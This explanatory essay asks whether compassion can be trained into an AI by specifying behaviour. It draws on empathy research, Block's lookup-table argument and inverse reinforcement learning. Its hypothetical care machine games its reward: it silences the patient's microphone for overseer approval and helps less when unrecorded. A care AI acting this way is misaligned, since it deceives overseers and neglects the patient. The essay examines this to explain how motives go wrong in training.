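# Programming compassion into an AI, and why a motive is hard to specify by inputs and outputs

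## Acting compassionately and being moved by compassion

Compassionate AI is artificial intelligence that responds to suffering roughly as a compassionate person would. Much of the interest comes from health care, where machines have begun to take over some of carers' work. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, reports that in 2018 the Japanese government forecast a shortage of 370,000 caregivers by 2025 and had already put over $300 million into research on care robots. Nursing homes in Minnesota began using robots with dementia patients in 2022. Graves and Compson (2024), in *Compassionate AI for Moral Decision-Making, Health, and Well-Being*, regard some robotic care as inevitable and want developers to make it as compassionate as possible, especially in dementia and palliative care. Others have broader hopes. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has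 called for AI that cares about people in general.

These proposals face an old objection. A developer who instructs or trains a machine to bring about what compassionate people bring about, such as less pain, some company or a calmer patient, has given it a list of results. Compassion is a reaction, and those results are what it produces when a person has it. Making the list longer does not obviously help, because someone has to compile it by imagining situations and noting what a compassionate person would do in each. A compassionate person also copes with situations that nobody imagined, because she is responding to the suffering rather than following a list.

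*Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, part of the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the distinction by noting that an AI can imitate a drunk without getting drunk. It also rejects the idea of raising an AI like a child. When kindness and talks about the golden rule work on children, they work because human brains already have dispositions that respond to them, and an AI has a different architecture and origin.

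The comparison with drunkenness is less decisive than it looks, because imitating some things amounts to doing them. A machine that imitates correct addition in every case is adding, whereas no performance amounts to being drunk, which requires alcohol in the blood. Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with machines, summed up a common view in a line that Graves and Compson quote: "simulated thinking might be thinking but simulated feeling is never feeling". On that view compassion is like drunkenness, but whether that is right depends on what compassion consists of.

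### What compassion consists of

The psychologist Richard Lazarus defined compassion in 1991 as "being moved by another's suffering and wanting to help". Strauss, Lever Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *What is Compassion and How Can We Measure it?*, collected definitions of this kind from psychology, research on organisations and Buddhist thought, and merged them into five elements. On their account a compassionate person

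- recognises that someone is suffering;
- understands that suffering is part of every human life;
- feels for the sufferer and connects emotionally with the distress;
- tolerates the discomfort that this arouses, which may include fear or anger, and so stays open to the sufferer;
- acts, or wants to act, to relieve the suffering.

Gu, Cavanagh and colleagues (2017) tested the scheme in *An empirical examination of the factor structure of compassion*. They gave 80 questionnaire statements to 206 university students, looked for clusters in the answers, and checked the pattern on a second group of students. The results gave preliminary support for the five elements, but the items on tolerating discomfort performed poorly enough that Gu and colleagues doubt whether tolerance is a core part of compassion.

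The last element is the difficult one for anyone thinking about machines. Strauss and colleagues word it so that either the motivation or the act is enough, and the whole objection depends on the difference between the two. Psychologists have the same problem with people. One questionnaire in the review asks only about deeds, such as giving away money or free time, and Strauss and colleagues gave it partial marks for content because it captures one of the five elements. The five elements also don't specify whose sake the help is for. *What is Sympathy?* (Malbois, 2022) quotes a definition by the philosopher Stephen Darwall that does, in which sympathy involves concern for the other person for that person's own sake. With this added, compassion is essentially noticing another's suffering, being moved by it, and wanting it to end for the sufferer's sake.

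Compassion overlaps with empathy and empathic distress. *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* (Singer, 2025) uses "empathy" to mean feeling something similar to what another person feels while knowing that the feeling came from them. When it becomes less clear whose feeling it is, empathy can turn into empathic distress, in which the person takes on the other's pain as their own burden and usually wants to get away. Compassion does not require the shared feeling. The psychologist Daniel Batson, replying to a critic in the comments on the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), pointed out that people feel concern for an unconscious accident victim, whose state they do not share.

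Cognitive empathy is working out what someone else feels or thinks, and it doesn't require kindness. Batson mentions chess players and negotiators who take the other side's perspective in order to beat it. Singer notes that in psychopathy, the ability to infer what others think and feel is intact, while the tendency to share their feelings is reduced. A machine could therefore be very good at recognising suffering and have none of the other components of compassion.

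Malbois defines sympathy as feeling *for* another person, whether gladness at their good luck or sorrow at their bad luck. Compassion is then the part of sympathy that responds to suffering, though many psychologists use the two words interchangeably. Pity resembles compassion but lacks the inclination to help, and it is often condescending.

Dutiful caregiving is harder to tell apart from compassionate caregiving, because the behaviour can match for years. A nurse may wash and comfort a patient because that is her job and she believes in doing it properly. *Four Motives for Community Involvement* (Batson, Ahmad and Tsang, 2002) calls this motive principlism, the aim of upholding a moral principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* notes that a basic desire to do one's duty is neither selfish nor a desire for anyone else's well-being. So a machine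 that follows good rules of care but lacks compassion need not have a hidden selfish aim, and may be closer to the dutiful nurse.

### Motives, ultimate and instrumental

Batson and colleagues, following the psychologist Kurt Lewin, treat a motive as a force directed towards a goal. They distinguish motives by their ultimate goals, the things a person is seeking for their own sake at the time. An instrumental goal is a means to an ultimate one. In their example, a town is considering building bicycle paths. One resident collects signatures because they want paths to ride on. A business executive backs the plan to improve his public image, and is likely to lose interest if he finds an easier way to improve it. People can also do good without aiming to, as when volunteers build a path for their own commute and pollution in the town falls.

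The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same structure as a chain of reasoning. Someone wants an espresso and believes the best one is at a bar on Main Street, so she comes to want to go to Main Street. If she learns the bar has closed, she stops wanting to go there but still wants an espresso.

A motive here is the internal state that makes an agent act as it does and determines what it would do if circumstances changed. Batson and colleagues advise anyone who wants more of some behaviour to look at the motive behind it, because behaviour varies with the options available, while the link between a motive and its ultimate goal stays the same. They give the example of a student who volunteers at a nursing home to improve her résumé. She has achieved her goal as soon as she starts, so nobody should expect her to stay.

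This definition doesn't require consciousness, so it can apply to a machine. Whether "being moved" can apply to one is more contentious, and Graves and Compson set out two positions. Christov-Moore and colleagues hold that an AI needs full empathy, perhaps with some stand-in for suffering of its own, to avoid behaving like a sociopath. The other position is that motivation is more basic than feeling, because how an agent feels about an encounter depends on what it was already motivated to do. The second position is less demanding for engineers, but they still have to get the motivation right.

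### A machine that hears a patient cry

Suppose a machine looks after a bedridden woman at home. Whenever her pain gets bad and she cries, the machine comes to her, speaks gently, shifts her pillows and gives her the painkiller her doctor has approved. After a while she settles.

The machine might want the woman's pain to end. It might instead want her crying to stop, and ease her pain as a means to that. Or it might want the approval of its overseer, such as a nurse who reviews the recordings, and comfort the woman to get good reviews. ("Want" here means only that the machine has a motive in the sense just given.) On ordinary days, all three motives lead to the same behavior, because the woman's pain, her crying and the overseer's displeasure rise and fall together.

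The three machines act differently when the woman's pain, the noise she makes and the chance of approval no longer go together. Suppose she lies awake in pain one night but stays silent because she doesn't want to be a nuisance. A machine that wants her pain to end looks for other signs, such as her breathing or her untouched supper, and goes to her. A machine that wants quiet does nothing, because the room is already quiet. On another day, someone installs a switch that turns off the microphone. For the machine that wants quiet, the switch does everything the painkiller did, and faster. It doesn't help the machine that wants her pain to end, and may hinder it by removing a source of information. Then the recording system fails for a week. The approval-seeking machine no longer has a reason to help her at night, unless it expects someone to find out later, while the other two carry on as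 before.

People have the same mixture of motives. Batson and Shaw (1991) describe how seeing someone in need can upset an onlooker, who then helps to relieve his own distress. This is the human version of wanting the crying to stop. In-Mind's *Altruism* lists it with two other self-interested explanations of help, avoiding punishment and gaining reward, which together describe the approval-seeking machine.

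In an example from Malbois, a babysitter sees her small nephew riding a tricycle toward a console with a ceramic statue on it and is afraid he will hit it. She may be afraid for the boy, for the statue, or for herself, because her sister will be angry. She fears the same event in each case, but her concern affects what she attends to before she acts, as well as what she reaches out to catch.

### How such a machine would learn

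A developer building the care machine today would probably start with a language model, a large network of adjustable numbers that produces text. In pretraining, the developer has the network predict each next piece of text in an enormous amount of writing, and adjusts the numbers to reduce its errors. The pretrained network can continue almost any kind of document, including one written in the voice of a tender nurse or a cruel one.

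Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For the care machine, these might be conversations in which a carer responds well to someone in distress. After training on enough of them, the model tends to respond in the same way.

Reinforcement learning trains a system with scores instead of examples. The system acts, a rule called the reward function scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Since nobody can write a formula for a comforting reply, developers often have people choose the better of two replies, then train a second model to predict those choices and use its predictions as the reward. Christian traces ChatGPT's success to this method. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are both part of what developers call post-training. Efforts to improve AI systems increasingly focus on that stage, according to heise online's *AI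 Safety Report 2026*.

Developers don't type in a motive at any point in this process. The examples contain a carer's words, and the scores reward conduct that a person or a model could observe. Christian tells of the economist Joshua Gans, who paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet. Gans soon found her forcing water on the boy to earn more. Until then, her help would have looked like sisterly care, and she would have received the dollar whatever her motive. The care machine's training has the same weakness. If it consists of ordinary days, the machine would earn the same score with any of the three motives, and the differences would appear only when it generalises to situations that training did not include.

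### Three questions in one objection

People who press the objection tend to run three questions together, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

One question is whether a developer can specify the motive at all, using rules, examples, scores or explanations that pick out wanting the woman's pain to end and exclude wanting quiet or approval. The objection is strongest here, at least against developers who can offer only lists of actions. But a developer who can't specify a motive might still produce one, since nobody specified human compassion. Batson, writing for the National Humanities Center, thinks it most likely grew out of parental care, which people then extended to strangers and even to pets.

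Another question is whether anyone can verify the motive once training is over. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, considers this the central difficulty with advanced AI. If people's safety depends on an AI turning down chances to do serious harm, they cannot safely test it by offering those chances. The care machine poses the same problem on a small scale, because someone can learn what it does when nobody is watching only by leaving the woman alone with it or staging an absence good enough to fool it.

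The remaining question is whether the motive matters if the behaviour is right. *Can AI Be Compassionate or Just Human Centric*, an interview with Angela Nakalembe, who works on trust and safety at YouTube, says in its introduction that AI feels nothing and that the real measure of compassion in a machine is whether it acts in ways that put people first. Carlsmith makes the more guarded argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI's motives have to produce safe behaviour only on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, not on every imaginable input. By that standard the quiet-seeking machine might pass, if its patient always cries when she hurts and nobody installs the switch. The philosophers Robert and Linda Sparrow would still object, because they hold that a robot without emotions cannot give genuine care however well it behaves.

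## How psychologists test whether help comes from compassion

Psychologists had to find ways to verify people's motives long before anyone needed to verify a machine's. A person, like the care machine, can give the same help out of concern, a wish for relief or a wish for approval, and asking the helper won't show which motive it was. In-Mind points out that people often don't know their ultimate goals and, when it comes to helping, often won't reveal them.

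For much of the twentieth century, social scientists usually assumed that people help others only out of self-interest, a view philosophers call egoism. A popular argument for egoism is that helpers feel good when they succeed, so feeling good must have been their goal. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, reply that reaching any goal tends to bring pleasure, and the pleasure can follow without having been the goal. Their reply answers one argument for egoism but doesn't show that egoism is false, and Daniel Batson spent about four decades trying to test it.

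Batson's own proposal, the empathy-altruism hypothesis, is that feeling empathy for someone in need produces an ultimate desire for that person's welfare. He uses "empathy" to mean feeling sympathetic, softhearted or tender towards someone, which is close to the "being moved" part of compassion. Singer uses the same word to mean sharing another person's feeling. Batson contrasts empathy with personal distress, which is feeling alarmed or upset oneself. Egoists can accept that people who feel empathy help more, but they disagree with Batson about why.

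### Changing the situation

Batson and Shaw explain their method with a story about two colleagues. Suzie, who loves music, is suddenly attentive to Frank, who has money. Frank can't tell whether she likes him or hopes he will take her to a concert. Batson and Shaw compare his problem to one equation with two unknowns, a comparison also used in In-Mind. Then Suzie comes back from lunch, finds two concert tickets from her father in her mail, and walks past Frank to invite John. Her behaviour changes once she has a way to go to the concert without Frank.

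A researcher can do the same thing deliberately. She lists the goals that might explain someone's help, then arranges a situation in which the person can reach one of them without helping. If the person helps anyway, she rules out that goal as the ultimate one. This method can only rule out motives that somebody has thought of.

### Watching Elaine

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Batson, Duncan and colleagues (1981), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it in detail. Each participant, a female student, watched a scripted recording that she believed was a live broadcast. In it, another student, Elaine, attempted a task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals. Elaine clearly found the shocks very uncomfortable, and after the second trial she told the assistant, Martha, that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to them. Martha suggested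 that the participant might be willing to take Elaine's place, and the experimenter then asked the participant whether she would.

Batson and his colleagues varied how easily participants could escape and how much empathy they felt for Elaine. Some participants learned that if they declined to help, they would have to watch eight more trials, while others learned that they could leave. To vary empathy, the researchers relied on earlier findings that people react more strongly to the pain of someone who resembles them. Several weeks earlier, each student had answered questions about her values and interests. Before the broadcast, she read answers supposedly written by Elaine, which were either very similar to her own or very different.

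A participant who mainly wants to end her own distress can do so by leaving, if she is free to go, without taking any shocks. If she has to stay, taking Elaine's place may be less unpleasant than watching eight more trials. A participant who wants Elaine's pain to end gains nothing by leaving, because Elaine goes on receiving shocks. Under both accounts, personal distress is the main motive when empathy is low, so the predictions for low-empathy participants are the same. The predictions differ for only one of the four groups, the high-empathy participants who are free to leave.

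| Group | If empathy only adds to one's own distress | If empathy produces a wish to end Elaine's pain | Participants who took her place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low empathy, easy escape | Few help | Few help | 18% |
| Low empathy, hard escape | Many help | Many help | 64% |
| High empathy, easy escape | Few help | Many help | 91% |
| High empathy, hard escape | Many help | Many help | 82% |

Each group had only eleven women, so 18% is two people, 91% is ten, and the two high-empathy groups differ by one person. Still, the difference between two and ten among those who were free to leave is large. In-Mind reports consistent results from more than half a dozen experiments that used the same logic.

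In one follow-up, Batson's group told participants that the shocks would be at the highest of four levels, "clearly painful but not harmful". As the group had expected, even people who reported considerable empathy now tended to leave when they could. This is consistent with the empathy-altruism hypothesis, since someone can want Elaine's pain to end but want even more to avoid severe shocks. But a hypothesis that fits both results is harder to refute. If the high-empathy women in the original experiment had left, Batson could have said that their concern was real but too weak.

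A more serious objection is that leaving the room relieves a participant's distress only if she stops thinking about Elaine, and a participant who feels strong empathy may expect to go on thinking about her. Someone who walked away from her suffering mother would hardly expect to feel better. If so, a purely self-interested participant who feels strong empathy would help even when she could leave, and both accounts would predict the same behavior in every group. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily participants thought they could escape psychologically, by no longer thinking about the person in need, as well as physically. Empathy was still associated with helping when participants expected psychological escape to be easy.

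The Elaine experiment also can't rule out that the women helped because they wanted approval. A woman who declined had to tell the experimenter, so she risked looking selfish whether or not she was then free to leave.

### Helping when nobody will know

Fultz, Batson and colleagues (1986) tested for that motive in *Social Evaluation and the Empathy-Altruism Hypothesis*. Students read notes from Janet Arnold, a lonely first-year student far from home who hoped to make a friend. They then received an unexpected invitation to spend time with her as part of a study of long-term relationships. To vary empathy, the researchers asked some students to imagine how Janet felt and others to stay objective and attend to her writing technique.

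In this experiment, secrecy let some students avoid disapproval without helping. They received Janet's notes in a sealed envelope and believed that nobody else would ever read them. They gave their answer in another sealed envelope to a professor who supposedly didn't know that Janet needed a friend, and they learned that if they declined, Janet would never find out that anyone had asked them. The other students knew that the experimenter would read everything and that Janet would hear of a refusal. If empathy makes people help because they fear disapproval, it should increase helping only in the second group. Fultz and colleagues found that it increased helping in both.

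McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024), in *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation*, repeated the experiment with 280 undergraduates after publishing their plan. Students could offer zero to ten hours of help. Asking them to imagine the writer's feelings changed the estimated number of hours by less than 10%, and making the decision public changed it by less than 5%. Neither effect was distinguishable from chance. Students who reported more empathy offered more time. McCauley and colleagues call this a partially successful replication, which seems fair. They found no sign that fear of disapproval explained the link between empathy and helping, but they did not show that the instructions caused anyone to help.

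In their data on personality, students who strongly endorsed a principle of caring for people in need tended to offer more time even when nobody would know. Those who valued displaying their moral character to others tended to offer more only when the decision was public. A questionnaire alone would have made both groups look like good people, but varying whether the decision was secret revealed the difference between them.

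People who refuse to help in secret can still feel guilty, because they know that they refused. To test whether people help only to avoid this guilt, Batson's group gave them good excuses for refusing. In experiments published in 1988, for example, some participants learned that most of the people asked before them had declined. Someone who helps only to avoid guilt should help less after hearing this, but participants who felt strong empathy still helped at a high rate. *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) reports three experiments on whether people who feel empathy help in order to share the victim's joy when things improve. In the first, some participants knew that they would hear how the woman in need was getting on, and others knew that they wouldn't. People who help to share her joy should be less willing to help if they will never hear about it, but the highly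 empathic participants were not.

### Sadness and merging

Robert Cialdini, a social psychologist at Arizona State University, was Batson's most persistent critic. His earlier theory was that people help to lift their own low mood. In one experiment, researchers made people feel bad and then gave half of them something pleasant before asking for help. Those who had received nothing helped more. In another, Manucia and colleagues persuaded some participants that their mood could not change for a while. Sad participants helped more when they believed their mood could still change.

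This theory is a stronger rival than the simple wish to get away, because it can explain why participants in the Elaine experiment who felt strong empathy helped even when they could easily leave. Empathy with a suffering person makes people sad as well as tender, and a good deed might relieve that sadness when leaving the room wouldn't. In 1987 Cialdini's group reported that highly empathic participants were no longer especially helpful if they believed a drug had frozen their mood, so that helping couldn't improve it. In response, Batson's group told some participants in a 1989 study that they would soon have an experience that would cheer them up, whether or not they helped. Those who felt strong empathy still helped more than those who felt less.

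By 1997 Cialdini had conceded that Batson's position had stood up well against the egoistic explanations tested by then. In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*, Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997) proposed another explanation, that people help those with whom they feel a sense of oneness. They measured oneness by asking participants to choose which of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles best represented the relationship, and to rate how far they would use the word "we" to describe it. In three studies, oneness predicted helping, and empathy seemed to contribute nothing beyond oneness.

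Batson accepts that his distinction fails if helpers really lose track of where they end and the other person begins, because benefiting the other person would then be a way of benefiting oneself. But the circles don't obviously measure whether this happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between being alike and being the same person. A woman of 30 who saves for her old age is looking after herself, even if she will be very different at 70, whereas a woman who helps a friend very like her is still helping someone else. Anyone who literally believed that she existed in two bodies would be delusional, and choosing a pair of overlapping circles isn't evidence of such a delusion.

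Cialdini's results still needed an answer, since oneness might be what leads people to help even if it isn't a delusion. Batson's group identified several problems with Cialdini's methods and ran two experiments that avoided them. Empathy clearly played a part in helping in these experiments.

### Where the dispute stands

Recent studies support the link between feeling empathy and helping more than the usual ways of producing empathy in a laboratory. In 2018, McAuliffe and colleagues found the link in a preregistered study of 680 people recruited online. But *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity* (2019) used a dictator game, in which one person decides how to split real money with another who has no say, and found that encouraging the divider to take the other's perspective had no effect on generosity. *Empathy and Prosocial Learning* describes three experiments with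 1,188 people who learned by trial and error how to benefit someone in need. Neither encouraging empathy nor making performance public affected how well they learned, although empathic concern correlated with learning in the pooled results.

In *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*, McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane (2020) offer part of an explanation. They combined the results of experiments that had used these instructions and found that telling people to stay objective reduces their empathic concern, whereas telling them to imagine the sufferer's feelings doesn't significantly raise it above what people feel with no instructions. So in many of the experiments, the "high empathy" group was probably reacting normally, and the instruction to stay objective had dampened the other group's reaction.

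Batson's argument is stronger when experimenters manipulate empathy than when they only measure it. If an experimenter changes how much empathy people feel and their helping changes too, empathy is probably the cause. If she only measures it, some people may be disposed both to feel more empathy and to help more, without the empathy causing the help. The older experiments with Elaine and Janet did manipulate empathy, but with small groups, and the one large, close replication of the Janet study did not reproduce the effect of the manipulation.

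Several other explanations also haven't been ruled out. Many people believe that God watches how they treat others and may punish them, and sealed envelopes that hide a decision from Janet and the professor would not remove that fear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no one has systematically tested this explanation. Like the dutiful nurse, helpers might also want to follow a moral principle, or another norm absorbed from their culture, for its own sake. Some helping may have no goal at all, because people who were rewarded for helping in the past can keep helping out of habit after the rewards stop. Batson designed his experiments to test egoistic explanations, so they provide little evidence about duty or habit.

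According to the encyclopedia, his findings are not conclusive, though he may have made more progress on the question in four decades than philosophers had in two thousand years of argument and anecdote. The experiments do make the simplest egoistic explanations hard to maintain, namely that people who feel for a sufferer help only to get away from an unpleasant sight or to avoid a bad reputation.

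### What the method assumes

We can learn why someone helps by offering her an easy substitute, something that would satisfy a rival motive without helping the sufferer. The open door in Elaine's case, Janet's sealed envelopes, the promised lift in mood and the switch that silences the care machine's microphone are all substitutes of this kind. The helper probably wanted what the substitute provides if she takes it, and something else if she ignores it.

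The inference depends on the participant believing that the substitute works. It also depends on the substitute changing nothing else, which is difficult to arrange. Making a decision secret, for example, may lead someone to think it is unimportant. The results also describe groups, because each woman who watched Elaine faced only one of the four situations. They suggest what empathy tends to do but can't identify any particular woman's motive. For example, any of the twelve who took the shocks when they could have left may have done so to show off.

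Above all, the method assumes that participants aren't performing for the experimenter. Batson's group presented the experiments as research on how people form impressions of one another, and made the request for help seem to come up by chance. A participant who saw through the story would know that Elaine didn't need rescuing, so her answer would be weak evidence of how she treats people who do. McCauley and colleagues interviewed their students afterwards to find out who had become suspicious. The most suspicious had offered over a third fewer hours than the unsuspecting, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

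One way around the problem is to study very young children, because sophisticated concern for one's reputation seems to develop later. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that toddlers of about 18 months will cross a room, unasked, to pick up a clothes peg that an adult has dropped, even if they have to leave a new toy. But adults may have praised these toddlers for helping before, and these studies control for rival motives much less carefully than Batson's do.

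Suspicion made McCauley's students less generous, but it could just as easily make participants more generous. A participant who guesses that the experimenter is looking for compassion, and who wants to be thought compassionate, will take Elaine's place even when she could easily leave. She will also befriend Janet in secret if she suspects that the secrecy is part of the test. Her choices would then match a compassionate person's in every condition, and adding more conditions of the same sort would not reveal her motive.

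## What an input-output mapping leaves undetermined

Even a complete and accurate record of an agent's behaviour might not be enough to determine its motive. The participant who performs compassion in every condition of an experiment is one example. A developer has the reverse problem of trying to specify a motive by describing behaviour. An input-output mapping pairs each situation with an action but leaves out how the agent arrives at the action, and a list of compassionate outcomes is such a mapping with most of its entries missing.

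The list fails to specify a motive in three ways. A set of examples doesn't determine the whole mapping, the whole mapping doesn't determine the process that computes it, and behaviour doesn't determine the goal behind it. Arguments about compassionate machines often confuse these problems, although some matter much more than others to the woman in the bed.

### From examples to a whole mapping

Suppose the care machine's sensors reduce each moment to ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the woman is crying, whether she has eaten and whether the recorder is running. That makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible situations. In each, the machine must decide whether to go to her. The developer's examples give the right answer in 1,000 situations and leave out 24. Each of those 24 answers can independently be yes or no, so 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, different mappings agree with every example. In general, if the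 examples leave out n situations, 2ⁿ mappings agree with them.

In any one of the unseen situations, exactly half of these mappings send the machine to her, so the examples alone give no reason to expect that it will go or that it won't. What it does there depends on how it learns. A trained network usually treats a new situation like the old ones it resembles, but resemblance depends on which facts count. A night when the woman lies silent beside an untouched supper resembles both the nights when she was in pain and the nights when she was comfortable and quiet.

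Each further example halves the number of mappings that fit, so 24 more would leave only one here. But as descriptions get richer, the number of situations grows much faster than anyone can write examples. With twenty yes-or-no facts there are 1,048,576 situations. A developer who covered a million of them would still leave out 48,576, and the number of mappings that fit would have more than 14,000 digits.

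### The same behaviour from a lookup table

Suppose the developer somehow has a complete mapping that gives a compassionate person's action for every situation. The mapping would still determine little about the process inside the AI. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that shows this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), where he argued against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says.

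People can type only a finite number of strings of sentences in an hour. Block imagines a large team of programmers that goes through all of them and keeps those that read as conversations in which one party replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, a machine finds the stored strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second sentence. After the person's next sentence, it looks for strings that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine can hold a sensible conversation for an hour, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence on display belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once and plays brilliantly by passing each one's moves to the other.

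The machine could do more than type. Block points out that a robot whose eyes deliver pictures made of black and white dots can receive only finitely many different films in a given time, so a team could in principle list a response to each film and make the robot behave like a person.

Block's lookup table could easily be adapted to comfort people. Suppose Aunt Bertha is kind, and the team writes down what she would say and do for someone in pain. Block contrasts his machine with a two-way radio. If a patient talks to a nurse over a radio, the nurse hears her and may be moved. The team, however, finished the table before the patient spoke. They may have felt for the sufferers they imagined, but the only response to this patient's suffering is a search through a list.

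Block doesn't think a machine has to work as people do to be intelligent. He imagines Martians who behave like us although their minds run on different principles, and he would consider it chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He claims only that some processes are too simple to count as intelligent. On this view, a machine could be compassionate even if it were designed very differently from a human mind.

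Daniel Dennett proposed repairing the definition by requiring an intelligent system to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially. Block answers that this puts a condition on the inner process, which was the point at issue. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not because of its inner process. But if the fault lay in the wording of the replies, the team could presumably find it and rewrite the strings.

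### Pain without groans, and comfort without compassion

Some philosophers would deny that a complete mapping leaves anything out. Gilbert Ryle held that brittleness is just the fact that something breaks easily, not a hidden cause of its breaking, and he thought of many mental states in the same way. On this dispositional view, being compassionate means being ready to comfort and help in the right range of circumstances, and the mapping would contain all of that.

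In *Brains and Behavior*, Hilary Putnam (1965) argued that a mental state causes behaviour, so it can't be identical with its effects. He compared pain to polio. After doctors discovered the virus, they concluded that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio, because the word had always meant the disease behind the symptoms. He then imagined a community of "super-spartans", who feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone but have trained themselves not to wince or cry out. They mention their pain only in calm, pleasant voices. Their successors, the super-super-spartans, won't even mention it and pretend not to know the word, so they behave like people who have never felt pain even though they are in pain and know it.

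*Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms* defends the dispositional view against Putnam's story by arguing that behaviourists need only claim that being in pain makes some discoverable difference to how a person is disposed to behave, not that everyone in pain groans. The story contains such a difference, since a super-spartan who gives up his ideology begins to wince like everyone else. But the difference appears only after his convictions have changed. A mapping from situations to actions covers what he would do with other convictions only if some situation would lead him to adopt them.

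Putnam favoured what is now called functionalism, which identifies a mental state by its role in the organisation of the whole system, including what causes it and how it combines with other states to produce behaviour. Functionalism doesn't exclude machines, since the same organisation could exist in many different materials. It also explains why behaviour is an uncertain guide to mental states, because the same preference can lead to almost any action, depending on the creature's other preferences and beliefs.

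Different combinations of states can also lead to the same behaviour, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to recognise compassion. Block describes the standard objection that a person may show every sign of pain either because she is in pain or because she has an overwhelming desire to appear to be. He notes that nobody could fake intelligence perfectly in this way, since doing so would take intelligence, and that is why he needed such an odd machine. Compassion can be faked this way, because an agent that can work out what a compassionate person would do can then do it for some other reason, provided the reason is strong enough.

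Putnam thought that investigators could still find out whether the super-super-spartans felt pain. They might detect brain waves that decoded into plain English, check the decoding on ordinary people, and then find that the super-super-spartans' waves decoded into desperate complaints about pain. This would be good evidence, because chance wouldn't produce coherent complaints. He also imagined the discovery of a second kind of wave, which decoded into gloating about how well the first kind had fooled the scientists. Inner evidence can mislead too, but Putnam insisted that a scientist has to rule out only the reasonable alternatives.

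### Working backwards from behaviour to a goal

Computer scientists have studied the narrower problem of working out what an agent's goal is, assuming it has one. They usually represent the goal as a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each state of the world. Here the term means what the agent itself acts to maximise, which may differ from the score a developer used in training. The agent's policy is its mapping from states to actions, and inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to recover the reward function from the policy.

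Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The set always includes a useless one that gives every action the same reward, which makes every policy optimal. Researchers call the general problem partial identifiability, which *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) defines as the existence of several rewards that are equally plausible given the feedback.

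The problem gets worse if the agent may be bad at pursuing its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. Suppose the reward function R gives the care machine 1 for soothing the woman when she cries and 0 for ignoring her. Three quite different machines then behave alike:

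- a rational machine with reward R, which takes the action with the highest number;
- an anti-rational machine with reward −R, which takes the action with the lowest number;
- an indifferent machine with a reward of zero for everything, whose planner produces soothing whatever the reward.

The anti-rational machine hates comforting her and reliably fails to get what it wants, so it comforts her. Observing it in more environments wouldn't reveal its motive, because its reversed preference and its reversed choice of actions cancel out in all of them.

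Armstrong and Mindermann show that this machine isn't a complicated explanation by the usual formal measure, though most people would dismiss it as needlessly complicated. That measure is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Changing two signs turns a program for the rational machine into a program for the anti-rational one, and the indifferent machine is among the simplest explanations. They argue less formally that a realistic account of a human being would be longer than any of these, because it would have to include the exact size of the person's biases. For example, an irrelevant number can influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine.

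An assistant that had to guess a person's goal and act on the guess could make serious mistakes. Whatever it did, at least one goal consistent with the person's behaviour would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

People often agree about each other's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others tend to want and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. Developers can make a similar assumption about a trained machine with some confidence, because training strengthens behaviour that succeeds and so is unlikely to produce a machine that acts against its own goals. The bigger problem is that a machine could be competently pursuing a different, ordinary goal that happens to require the same actions.

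### The care machine in numbers

Assume, then, that the care machine is competent and always takes the action with the highest score, where

score = w₁ × relief + w₂ × silence + w₃ × approval − cost.

The three weights represent how much the machine cares about the woman's relief, a silent room and the overseer's approval. In training she cries whenever she is in pain, and the machine can soothe her or do nothing. Soothing her produces one unit each of relief, silence and approval, with a penalty of 0.3. Doing nothing produces none of the three and has no penalty.

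The score for soothing is therefore w₁ + w₂ + w₃ − 0.3. If the weights add up to 1, the score is 0.7 however they are divided, and the machine soothes her every time. Even an observer who could read the score would learn only the sum of the weights, which gives one equation in three unknowns. The weights needn't all be positive. With weights of −1, 1 and 1, her relief lowers the score, but the machine still soothes her because the silence and approval raise it by more than enough to compensate.

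The system can now also use the switch that turns off the microphone. This produces one unit of silence but no relief. It also produces one unit of approval, because the overseer judges by the recordings and approves of a quiet night. The penalty for using the switch is only 0.1.

| Weights on relief, silence, approval | Score for soothing | Score for the switch | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|---|
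| 1, 0, 0 | 0.7 | −0.1 | Soothes her |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Uses the switch |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Uses the switch |
| 0.3, 0.7, 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Soothes her |
| −1, 1, 1 | 0.7 | 1.9 | Uses the switch |

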